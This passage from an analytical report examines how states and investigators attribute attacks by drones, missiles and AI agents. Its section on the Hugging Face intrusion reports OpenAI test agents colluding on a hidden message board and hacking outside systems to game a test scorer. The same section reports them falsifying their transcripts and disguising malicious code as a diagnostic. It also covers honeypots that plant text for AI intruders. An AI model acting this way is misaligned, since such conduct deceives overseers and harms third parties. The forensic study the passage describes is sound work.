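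President Biden told allied leaders within about two days that the missile probably came from Ukraine's air defences. The type of missile could not have shown this, since both armies had it. The allies correctly identified the source from information about the missile's flight, long before the formal investigation ended.

The circle is much less useful for a weapon that can fly 600 km or more, because it may cover several countries and both armies. Investigators then need a record of the flight, and without one the investigation can stall. In April 2023 Polish authorities found a Russian Kh-55 cruise missile near Bydgoszcz that had probably fallen the previous December. Prosecutors had a botanist examine the lichen on the debris, but more than two years after the fall they still could not establish when the missile came down or what route it took, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Poland still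 investigating fall of Russian missile near Bydgoszcz in December 2022* (2025).

### Poland, September 2025: the search for intent

During a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025, 23 Russian drones crossed into Poland, some flying as far as 300 km into the country. The Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, accused Russia the same day. EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace* quotes him as saying that, in the assessment of Polish and NATO air forces, the drones "did not veer off course". There was little doubt that the drones belonged to Russia, and the dispute was over whether Russia had sent them into Poland on purpose.

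The fuel tanks became the best-known physical evidence. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap foam-and-plywood aircraft that Russia often uses as decoys. A Gerbera normally has one tank, in its tail, but the ones that crashed in Poland had a second in the nose, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Equipped Drones for Poland Incursion With Extra Fuel Tanks*. *Photos Show Russian Gerbera Drones Recovered in Poland Had Secret Long-Range Tanks*, from the Ukrainian state outlet United24 Media, reports that earlier wrecks in Ukraine had no such tank, and that analysts took this as a sign of a special version for use against NATO territory.

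UAS Vision's *Russia Equipped Drones for Poland Incursion with Extra Fuel Tanks* reports that Russia's defence ministry denied planning to strike targets in Poland and claimed that the drones could not have reached the country. The second tank is good evidence against the claim about range but weaker evidence against the denial of intent, because Russia might have added fuel capacity so that decoys could circle for longer over western Ukraine.

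The best comparison would be with Gerberas that fell in Ukraine on the same night, rather than with earlier ones. Even that comparison would need care, because if jamming scattered a mixed group of drones at random, the ones with the most fuel would travel furthest, and the wrecks deep inside Poland would tend to have extra tanks even if nobody had aimed them there. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a wreck has a 95% chance of carrying a second tank if Russia sent it to Poland and a 30% chance if it strayed. Finding a second tank would then have a likelihood ratio of about 3 and would raise the probability that Russia sent it from 50% to about 76%, which is useful evidence but well short of proof.

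SIM cards offer some evidence of what Russia was planning before that night. As early as June, Russian forces had tested drones with Polish and Lithuanian cards in their modems, according to Euromaidan Press' *SIM cards in downed drones expose Russia’s months-long plan* (2025). Someone had to obtain those cards, and a Polish card has little obvious use over Kyiv, although the cards may have been chosen because foreign cards can roam onto Ukrainian networks and might escape blocking there. Even though they came from earlier flights, the cards are better evidence of interest in Poland than the tanks are.

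Prosecutors in Lublin first said that the recovered drones were unarmed decoys, and Clingendael (2025), a Dutch institute, noted that many had carried extra fuel instead of explosives. In November a Polish general, Maciej Klisz, said that the drones had carried explosives and had been more dangerous than first assessed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* (2025). The correction matters a great deal for public safety but does little to establish intent. Unarmed drones could have been a deliberate test of Polish defences or decoys that drifted, while armed drones could have been meant for Poland or for Ukraine.

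The case that the incursion was deliberate rested more on the drones' flights than on their wrecks. *Foreign drones over Poland. Where did they come from and why?*, by the Polish fact-checking organisation Demagog, quotes the analyst Jacek Tarociński as saying that observers could follow almost the whole route of the drones from Russia in real time. Two British analysts told the BBC that the scale of the incursion made it almost certainly deliberate. Belarus maintained that the drones had strayed. Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless whatever Russia had intended. Military counterintelligence was still examining the wrecks on 3 November, eight weeks after Sikorski made his accusation.

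### Strays and suspected strikes in 2026

The Kh-101 of 30 July raised the same question. Fiszer at first urged people not to frighten the public without evidence, but by 22 August he believed Russia had aimed it at Poland. The missile had crossed the border, turned back towards Lviv and then crossed again. The flight recorders of Polish F-16s showed it climbing and then diving almost vertically, as it might when attacking a target. A Polish general said it had hit exactly where it was supposed to.

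None of this came from the debris, and laboratory work was still going on. The dive suggests that the missile's computer had begun its final attack, but a missile with faulty navigation might do the same over the wrong field. The coordinates in its memory would distinguish these possibilities.

After the November crashes, the prime minister, Donald Tusk, said they looked like an intentional provocation because the missiles fell near a military exercise by Ukraine's allies. The strength of that argument depends on how many places in the region he would have counted as near, and on how often these missiles go astray. Russia fired an estimated 72 of them that night, according to *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (Vivdych, 2026). Officials at first thought one of the three that crashed was probably a drone. At one site, where the crater was much smaller than July's, investigators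 recovered control components, which may hold more useful evidence than the date of manufacture.

Lithuania judged a similar incident differently. On 15 September a NATO fighter shot down a Gerbera that was carrying explosives and had probably entered from Belarus. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reports that President Gitanas Nausėda said a day later that Ukrainian jamming had apparently diverted it. He thought a deliberate attack was unlikely. Specialists were still examining the electronics, and the army hoped to learn the drone's target from them. Both governments may have been right, since one drone is easier to explain as a stray than 23, but they reached their views before anyone had published the contents of a drone's memory.

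A month later, on 18 October, another drone exploded in northern Lithuania. The next day the prime minister said it was probably Ukrainian, according to Daily Baltic's *Sinkevičius says drone that crashed in Lithuania carried explosives* (2026). He relied on the debris, but much of the evidence was Ukraine's own report that it had lost contact with a drone during an attack. The drone's route remained in dispute. Jauns.lv's *Lietuvas premjers Sinkevičs paziņo, no kurienes bija ielidojis Lietuvā eksplodējušais drons* reports that Lithuanian radar followed it from Polish territory, that Polish military radar did not detect it, and that some Polish media suggested somebody had launched it inside Lithuania.

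The Korean case shows that an accurate flight path may not identify the people responsible. South Korea's defence ministry answered the accusation in January by saying that its forces did not operate that model of drone (Hwang, 2026, *Seoul issues denial as North Korea claims new drone incursions*). Seoul suggested that civilians were responsible. In April President Lee Jae Myung said that an intelligence official and a serving soldier had been involved, although the government had not intended the flights (Fatimah, 2026, *North Korea welcomes Seoul regret over drones as 'wise'*). Under the definitions used here, the flights were directed acts even if the president knew nothing about them.

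According to Financial News (2026), investigators in an earlier South Korean inquiry accepted a man's explanation that he flew his drone as a hobby, and they never examined the flight computer that could have shown its route.

### Can wreckage show that a machine chose the target?

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people comes from a United Nations panel of experts. In March 2021 the panel described fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces allied to the Libyan government pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the passage, reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that these systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

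The panel did not say whether a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out, although many news reports treated the incident as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The "or" in the panel's wording also leaves open which machines attacked the soldiers. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) interprets the passage as a report of possible use. The Turkish manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

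The claim in the passage is about how the software was set on particular flights. Fragments of a Kargu-2 could show that the drone was there, but if the model can fly both with and without an operator, its wreckage will look the same either way. Settling the dispute would take the settings from a recovered drone, a recording of its radio traffic, or a witness from the unit that launched it.

Drones recovered in Ukraine have since provided better physical evidence. According to CSIS, V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile phone modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other outside link. The V2U does all its computing on board, in a Jetson module that reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for recognising objects in images. The later drones had no way to receive orders by radio, which is good evidence that nobody was steering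 them.

The same dates weaken CSIS's evidence that a group of V2Us chose its own targets. According to CSIS, seven of the drones left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, and Defence Blog notes that a pilot could fly the drone through a modem connection, so an operator might have redirected the group.

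A computing module is weaker evidence than a missing modem. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson in a new version of the Shahed attack drone. Such a computer can choose targets, but it can also help a drone navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, or keep it on a target that a pilot has already selected. For example, CSIS says that the software on the ordinary version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, follows a contrasting, moving object after the operator has locked on, without recognising what the object is.

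The strongest case so far involves a different version of the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes how Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone was autonomous. They first suspected autonomy because the drones had Nvidia modules and no antennas. Those features did not prove autonomy, since some drones receive a pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable and others fly to fixed coordinates.

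The investigators then read the module, which the Russians had not encrypted. They found images of the terrain, which the drone used to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of object it had learned to attack, including propane tanks. They concluded that people had sent the drone to that petrol station and left it to pick the exact target.

This evidence is much stronger than an inference from parts, but it has gaps. The drone hit a wall before it reached any target, so the investigators inferred its choice of target from its destination and training. Nvidia confirmed that it made the modules in the newspaper's photographs, but those came from two other drones. Meduza's summary of Kramer's article, *NYT* (2026), notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The public account of that drone therefore depends on Ukrainian officials, whose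 country is at war with the drone's maker.

The Zaporizhzhia attack was also a directed act, even though the drone selected between a tank and a pump, because Russian operators chose the petrol station and sent the armed drone there.

Some autonomous attacks may leave no public evidence in wreckage. In 2026 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that two years earlier ten of its drones had flown towards Russian lines near Bakhmut, with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and had killed two soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats this as the most concrete confirmation yet of a killing by autonomous weapons, but the account rests on the manufacturer's word.

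### What the memory could add

Serial numbers, chips and fuel tanks can add little in the depot case because the neighbour has already admitted owning the aircraft. The victim's best remaining hope is to recover readable memory from one of the forty aircraft.

A target list would be the most valuable thing to find. Suppose it contains the depot's coordinates, and the chance of that is 0.8 after an ordered strike and 0.05 after a malfunction on patrol. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability of an ordered strike from 50% to 94%. But an army might load every patrol aircraft with all the military sites within range, in case of war. If that raises the second figure to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the probability reaches only 57%. The victim would need to know what target lists the neighbour's patrols normally carry, perhaps from an aircraft that crashed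 earlier.

The engagement rules are the settings that determine what the system may attack and whether a person must approve. If the rules required approval but the log shows none, the evidence would point towards a malfunction. Rules that allowed attacks on any fuel tank in an area that included the depot would point towards the commander who set them, though the victim would still have to show that the commander understood what he was permitting.

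The last command could be even stronger evidence. If the aircraft received an order to return home but attacked ten minutes later, it becomes much more likely that no one directed the attack. An operator who planned to blame the software could send that order as cover, or load false records before take-off, but would then have to make the records of all the surviving aircraft agree with one another and with the victim's radar.

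The memory may also have burned, or the operator may have encrypted it. The Zaporizhzhia module was readable because its users had left it unprotected, and an army that expected an inquiry would probably be more careful.

### How long examinations take

| Incident | Early finding | Later finding or open question |
|---|---|---|
| Przewodów, 15 November 2022 | Missile type, at once | Official confirmation that it was Ukrainian, after more than ten months |
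| Near Bydgoszcz, probably December 2022 | Missile type, after its discovery in April 2023 | Time of fall and route, still unknown in July 2025 |
| Poland, 9–10 September 2025 | Russian drones, the same day | Wrecks still under examination after eight weeks |
| North Korea, 4 January 2026 | Claimed route, within six days | Officials' involvement, after three months |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Modules and missing antennas, date not public | Published account of the software, after about seven weeks |
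| Poland, 30 July 2026 | Type, region and quarter of manufacture, in one day | Laboratory work unfinished after three weeks |
| Lithuania, 15 September 2026 | Drone type, in about a day | Intended target, awaiting work on the electronics |
| Poland, 20 November 2026 | Type, plant and quarter of manufacture, in two days | Laboratory tests still to come |

The early findings concern the object and its maker, and in several of these cases the government named a suspect before the laboratory had finished. Ukraine's experience helps explain the speed. The Lublin prosecutor's spokesman attributed his certainty about the July missile to the visiting Ukrainian expert, because Ukraine sees such weapons every day, according to ČT24's *Střelu, která dopadla na polské území, vyrobili v Rusku, uvedla prokuratura* (2026). A victim facing an unfamiliar AI-controlled aircraft would have no such expert. Reading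 its target list might take weeks, but the government in the depot case has only a few days.

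## Recovered agent software and logs

A drone's memory may contain a route and a list of targets, but a computer that ran an agent can contain much more, including the instructions someone typed, the model's written reasoning and the result of every command. The harness needs much of this to keep the agent working. Police who seize a suspect's laptop or rented server may find all of it in one folder. The victim of a military attack is less likely to find these records, because the computers officers used to write the instructions normally stay on the operator's side of the border.

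In 2026, two researchers in Germany analyzed a popular agent program in a laboratory, and three from METR and Redwood Research spent six days reading the records of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Together, the two studies give a fair idea of how much investigators can establish from such records, even with every advantage.

### What the machine holds

OpenClaw is a free, open-source harness that turns a model into a personal assistant. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands, send email and control a web browser. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they believe is the first forensic study of this kind of assistant.

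Researchers installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose disk they could copy at any time. They copied the disk before and after one action, such as setting up the program or giving the agent a task. Software then compared the two copies and listed every file that had been added, deleted or changed, leaving out the operating system's own background activity. The researchers checked the contents of those files against what they had typed. An investigator who arrives after an attack has only the final state of the disk, but can use the resulting catalogue to find the relevant files and interpret them.

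Almost all of the agent's data is in one hidden folder. A settings file lists the model, messaging channels and permissions, and dated backups of that file let an examiner work out roughly when somebody expanded the agent's permissions. Plain text files contain the agent's standing instructions, its daily notes and what it has learned about its user. Another file lists the agent's scheduled tasks.

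The folder also holds credentials, which are the best lead to the operator. The key that OpenClaw uses to reach a provider's model belongs to an account with that provider, and Telegram messages in the transcript include the sender's name, username and account number. But an intruder could have used somebody else's key, as OpenAI's agents did.

Gruber and Hilgert call the transcripts the richest source on the machine. They contain the user's messages, whatever reasoning the model's provider returned, and each command paired with its result. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript file instead of erasing it. Separate runtime logs record when each command started and ended. A command that appears in these logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody tampered with the transcript. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so an examiner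 who restarts the program to see how it works could destroy the only record to check the transcript against.

The model's full input at the time of a decision is harder to recover than the agent's actions. The harness assembles that input each time from instructions, notes and recent messages, and doesn't store the whole. If the user edited one of the notes by hand, the transcript does not record the change. An examiner may therefore have to guess at part of what the model had just read, even with an exact record of what the agent did.

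### Sorting the evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five "planes", named after parts of a body. The planes correspond roughly to the victim's questions as follows.

| Plane | Examples in OpenClaw | Question it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition ("the brain") | Written reasoning, switches from one model to another | Was the act directed? |
| Identity and configuration ("the DNA") | Model name, permissions, standing instructions, provider keys | Which model was it, and who was running it? |
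| Knowledge and recall ("the memory") | Daily notes, profile of the user | What had anyone told the agent beforehand? |
| Communication ("the ears and mouth") | Messages, senders, attachments | Who was running it, and did anyone give an order? |
| Actions and effects ("the hands") | Commands and results, scheduled runs, helper agents | Was the attacker an AI system, and what did it do? |

The scheme was tested against other researchers' findings on the ChatGPT phone app and on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building teams of agents. All of those findings fitted its five categories, but the test is weak because the categories are so broad that it is hard to think of a trace that would fall outside them.

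In the comparison, AutoGen's planes for reasoning and actions were both empty. Its developers had stopped supporting runtime logging, and Walker and colleagues, who examined it, had not considered reasoning as a kind of evidence. OpenClaw leaves a rich record because its developers chose to keep one. An army could just as easily choose a harness that saves nothing on a machine the enemy might capture.

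### From an action back to an order

Once examiners have a timeline, they can trace each action to whatever prompted it. Gruber and Hilgert propose four possible conclusions: the user directly instructed the action, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or the evidence is inconclusive.

These classes only roughly match the distinction between directed and undirected acts. An instruction makes an act directed only if it came from someone with authority over the system, and Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who did not own them. A scheduled task that runs with no message before it looks as if the agent initiated it, but a person may have written the schedule a month earlier. The commander who told his system to "reduce the enemy's fuel supply" would fall into the ambiguous class, which is accurate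 but leaves open what he expected the system to do.

A helper agent's transcript can make a machine's request look like a human order. An OpenClaw agent can start other agents to handle parts of a job, and the helper's transcript labels the first agent's request as a message from the user. An investigator who recovered only the helper's transcript would also need the first agent's transcript, or the index that links the two, to find out that a machine wrote the request.

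Software can do some of this tracing, with mixed results. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,396 questions about agents' actions, such as which policy justified a cancellation or where a reservation number came from. Each answer is a particular step in the agent's visible history. The paper's best system found the right step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the strongest large model it was tested against. Two people who checked the reference answers agreed on 97.2% of the cases they both saw, so the questions had identifiable answers. The agents in this test were doing jobs such as customer service and had no reason to hide anything.

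### Why the same order leaves different traces

Examiners of ordinary software can often repeat a suspected action on a clean machine and see whether it leaves the traces they found. An agent given the same request again may act differently and leave different traces. Gruber and Hilgert found that when they asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes changed a text file that it reads at intervals. They could not make it behave identically twice, even after fixing everything they could control.

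An agent's behavior can vary between runs for three reasons. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may reason differently and choose a different tool. The text it receives also changes as notes accumulate and files change. Websites and other outside services may also return something new each time. The settings files, credentials and folder layout stayed the same from run to run, while the reasoning, the choice of tools and the agent's own notes varied.

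Investigators should therefore be cautious about ruling out an order because an expected file is missing. Rerunning the system can still be useful if it is done enough times. If investigators could run the neighbour's system a thousand times on the recorded patrol instructions and sensor data, and it attacked the depot in 40 of those runs, they could estimate a 4% probability of the strike happening without an order. This is one of the two probabilities needed for a likelihood ratio. They would need the same model, the same settings and everything the system saw that night, most of which only the operator has.

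### Recovering a model from memory

A computer's working memory holds data that is never written to disk and is lost when the power goes off. David Oygenblik, Carter Yagemann and colleagues showed in *AI Psychiatry* (2024) that an investigator can recover a whole model from a copy of this memory. Their method is meant for models that keep learning after release, since the copy in use then differs from the developer's and an attacker may have corrupted it. Their tool finds the pieces of the model in main memory and the graphics processor's memory, reassembles them, and runs the model in a laboratory, where examiners can test it for hidden behaviour. It recovered all 30 models they tried, but those models classified small images, traffic signs and film reviews, and were far smaller than the ones that drive agents today.

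The method works only if the machine is still running and the model is on it. If the agent was calling a provider's model over the internet, there are no weights in memory. A crashed aircraft has usually lost power, but the model's weights may survive in permanent storage, where investigators could examine them as they would any other recovered model.

Memory may also hold an agent's conversations. Walker and colleagues found that AutoGen kept its agents' exchanges only in working memory, and they recovered fragments of the model's replies from some tasks but not others. Gruber and Hilgert left memory and network traffic out of their OpenClaw study and list both as future work. There is therefore little published evidence that an investigator could reconstruct what happened if an agent saved nothing to disk.

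### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood. Someone investigating a real attack would be unlikely to get better access, because here the operator had admitted responsibility and wanted the inquiry, and nine of its researchers answered questions.

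The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also had the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised on an internal server, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

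OpenAI's choice of records affected what the investigators concluded on their first visits. It initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these, the investigators thought that a word recurring in the messages was the name of a phase in a joint project. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, covering nearly every agent that had used the board, and the investigators learned that the word was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

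The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of some important agents, some messages should have had no matching action. The check cannot rule out that OpenAI edited both the messages and the transcripts to match, but that would have been a large job, and the investigators saw no sign of it. In the depot case, inspectors could similarly compare the neighbour's transcripts with the victim's own radar tracks.

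There was too much material for anyone to read in full, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits from OpenAI that METR values at about $400,000. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive.

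GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped sort the evidence, was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The investigators knew this and accepted it because people could not have done the work in the time available. METR noticed no lying in the model's analysis but said it might have missed some.

OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and agreed the seven questions with METR, most of which followed METR's earlier proposal. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says it took out nothing important beyond what the text marks. The investigators could not run the unreleased model that carried out about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also did not check OpenAI's account of the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks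 or months and would need the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. The narrower report appeared on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack ended.

### Two readings of the motive

Hugging Face's engineers concluded in July that the agents were cheating on a hacking test by stealing the answers. They qualified this with "as far as we were able to infer" in the passage that Schneier quotes. But a month later, METR concluded that most of the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

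By the second day of the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the secret string that each had to capture as proof of success, so they had little need to steal answers. They did not submit the string because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained it the wrong way. Many also had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. The agents hoped records of other test runs, some of which were on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer made its decisions.

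Hugging Face could not see the discussion that revealed the agents' motive, because it was on a server inside OpenAI. Its engineers had only the agents' actions, which could have been a search for solutions or for clues about scoring, since a dataset of earlier test runs may contain both. Knowing how the test really worked would have made the motive even harder to guess. The agents broke into the company to get round a check of the transcripts, but as the investigators understood it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings they already had and received full marks.

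A mistaken belief of this kind may matter a great deal in a military case. If the neighbour's system mistook the fuel depot for a missile launcher about to fire, the wreckage would look the same as if the system had been ordered to destroy the depot. Only the transcript, or the sensor data with the system's labels, would reveal the error.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. METR had its analysis agents examine 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour and list every motive the attackers had expressed.

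| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When asked to choose one main motive for each agent, the software classified about 60 as seeking the scorer and about 30 as seeking solutions or earlier runs. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Hugging Face was right that the agents were cheating on a test, and nearly all of them would have found the answers useful.

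The agents' conduct, as well as this count, supports the finding about the scorer. Before the attack on Hugging Face began, most of the activity on the board was about making false solutions look genuine. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others learn more about the scorer. That would have been strange if their goal had only been to get a list of answers.

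The agents' instructions and logs were the most useful evidence on whether OpenAI directed the attack. METR reports that the agents were told to use one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. The investigators found no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These records make an order from OpenAI very unlikely, and an outsider could not have learned as much from the break-in itself.

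### Altered records

The agents' belief in a suspicious scorer also gave them a reason to falsify their own transcripts. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated (at least 96), so that the record of a command or its result differed from what had happened. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests. Many agents had tried to rewrite earlier parts of their records, but METR found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

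It is debatable how reassuring this is. A perfect alteration would leave nothing to find, and the search missed at least one agent already known to have altered its record. METR argues that flawless erasure is far harder than the crude tests it found, so if agents had progressed from one to the other, some partly successful attempts should have turned up. That argument is persuasive for these four or five days, but it would be less persuasive for a system that already had a working technique at the start.

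The reliability of a log also depended on where it was kept. Agents often edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI's systems recorded those separately. The agents controlled the sandbox, so they could have altered the logs that Hugging Face retrieved from it. Checking those logs against Hugging Face's own platform logs was therefore important, but it could confirm only actions that had involved the platform.

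Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, start from the worst case, in which "the record is produced by the suspects". They propose that separate software, out of the agents' reach, should record every model call, tool use, message between agents, memory change and delegation of work. Each entry would carry a number, so a missing one would leave a visible gap. They have not yet tested this design. If whoever keeps the log is also lying, no arrangement within one organisation will expose the lie, and an investigator can at most hope to find a contradiction with records that somebody else holds. This limit matters for states because an army is a single organisation in this sense, and it would be both the operator and the keeper of the log.

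### How far to trust written reasoning

METR's finding about motive rests largely on what the agents wrote while they worked. There is good reason to take that writing seriously in this case, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and about acting outside their task. They went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it. METR was unsure why, but suggested that OpenAI's practice of trying not to train models on their written reasoning may have left the agents unconcerned about who might read it.

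The agents were less honest in what they wrote for outsiders. The agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face labelled it a temporary diagnostic, while describing its plans frankly in private. An investigator who had only such labels would have a false account of what the agent was doing.

An investigator who seizes a machine may not be able to read the model's original reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found that providers of leading commercial models return a summary of the reasoning along with the original in encrypted form. The summaries from one Google model were detailed and useful, but they contained only what the provider chose to release. Gruber and Hilgert also cite earlier experiments in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. The design by Sardianos and colleagues keeps an agent's account of its own reasoning on file but gives it no weight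 as evidence of what caused an act.

An agent's logged statements seem usable for attribution even when they are incomplete or unreliable, since courts and intelligence services use imperfect testimony all the time. A statement showing that the agent knew it was outside its task deserves more weight than a claim that the act was authorised. Such a statement is hard to explain unless the task had limits, whatever else the agent left out. But an agent would claim authorisation whether it had an order, had misread one or was making an excuse. Liu and colleagues similarly limit their tracing method to recovering the basis for an action in the visible record, and make no claim about what happened inside the model.

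Suppose a neighbouring state hands over a transcript in which its AI system notes that the patrol's orders cover surveillance only and then attacks the depot. Using invented figures, say such a passage would appear with probability 0.5 after an undirected strike and 0.02 after an ordered one. The likelihood ratio is then 25, which would raise the probability of an undirected strike from 50% to 96%. If models describe their reasoning unreliably, the figures might be 0.25 and 0.04, which would still raise it to 86%. In a dispute between states, a larger doubt would be whether the transcript was genuine.

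With the original figures, if a state that had ordered the strike would forge a passage like this 30% of the time, the probability of seeing it after an ordered strike rises from 0.02 to about 0.31. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.6, and the probability of an undirected strike drops to 61%.

The victim should therefore care most about how it obtained the transcript. A copy that its own engineers took from a machine before the operator could reach it might deserve something near the higher figures. An operator could also prepare in advance. Sardianos and colleagues suggest continuously publishing short mathematical fingerprints of a log as it grows, which reveal nothing of its contents but would expose any later rewriting. A neighbour that had done this before the night of the strike could show that it had not composed the transcript afterwards. It would still have to convince the victim that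 nobody had given the order by a route the log did not cover.

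## Identifying the model and examining its weights

An operator may hand over no transcript, or one the victim has no reason to trust, but the attack may have left samples of the model's output in the victim's systems, such as commands, scripts and messages. Training gives each model characteristic patterns of vocabulary, formatting and error, and researchers call a measurable pattern a *model fingerprint*.

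Most published fingerprinting methods need more than a sample of the model's output. Some query the model, some use the probabilities it assigns to words, and some rely on its developer's records. A victim with a working copy of the weights can therefore do far more to identify the model than one with only what an agent left behind.

### Putting questions to the model

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the model behind a chatbot or other application from its replies to eight questions. The researchers chose the eight from about fifty candidates, looking for questions that different models answer differently but that one model answers consistently, whatever instructions its owner has given it. "Who created you?" worked well. So did harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently.

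A model's answer when asked its name is poor evidence of its identity. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, identified itself as an OpenAI model, probably because its makers had trained it on text from one. But each model tends to have its own pattern of wrong answers, so even false answers help to tell models apart.

The test covered 42 models that were popular in 2024. Each ran under varied instructions and settings that were absent from the identifying software's training. On average, the software identified the right model 95.3% of the time. It did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with a version that another company had *fine-tuned*, or trained further on extra data. When the researchers left a model out of the software's training and stored only a reference sample of its answers, accuracy fell to 81%.

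If a model has no reference sample, such a tool can at most report that the model matches nothing on file. Pasquini and colleagues built a check for this that was correct about 82% of the time. The unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would have had no reference sample.

An operator can try to disguise its model. When an application replaced every reply that mentioned a maker's name or refused a request, identification accuracy fell by more than half. Researchers recovered about the original accuracy by asking other kinds of question. Even random everyday requests worked if they sent enough of them. Hiding a model from someone who can ask it many questions therefore seems hard, but few victims will have such a long exchange with their attacker.

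Defenders may manage a short exchange with an intruding agent, because it reads the text it comes across. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces the idea to late 2024, when two groups of researchers built decoy computers, known as *honeypots*, containing hidden text addressed to an AI intruder. One group's text tried to make the agent reveal itself. A later system, BlackSea, plants booby-trapped files that run code on the attacker's own machine and collect a fingerprint there. An operator can prepare its agent to recognise honeypots. One attacking agent recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they did not.

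A decoy machine could help identify an intruder's model without asking it questions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) identifies the model inside a coding agent by giving it small programming jobs and observing whether it checks its own change, what it does after a failure, and whether it follows the instructions or the tests when they conflict. An intruder that stopped to repair a broken script on a decoy machine would reveal the same kinds of choices. These may not be enough to identify the model, since Epoch AI failed to identify its attackers' model even after hundreds of messages.

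### Tracing a model to its parent

An army that wanted an AI pilot would probably fine-tune an existing model, because training one from scratch costs far more. The victim would then want to know which model the pilot was built from. All the tests below require querying the pilot's model, which for a military system usually means capturing its weights.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and the alleged parent the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next word. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the researchers measure the suspect's agreement with unrelated "control" models too. They conclude that the suspect descends from the alleged parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with any control.

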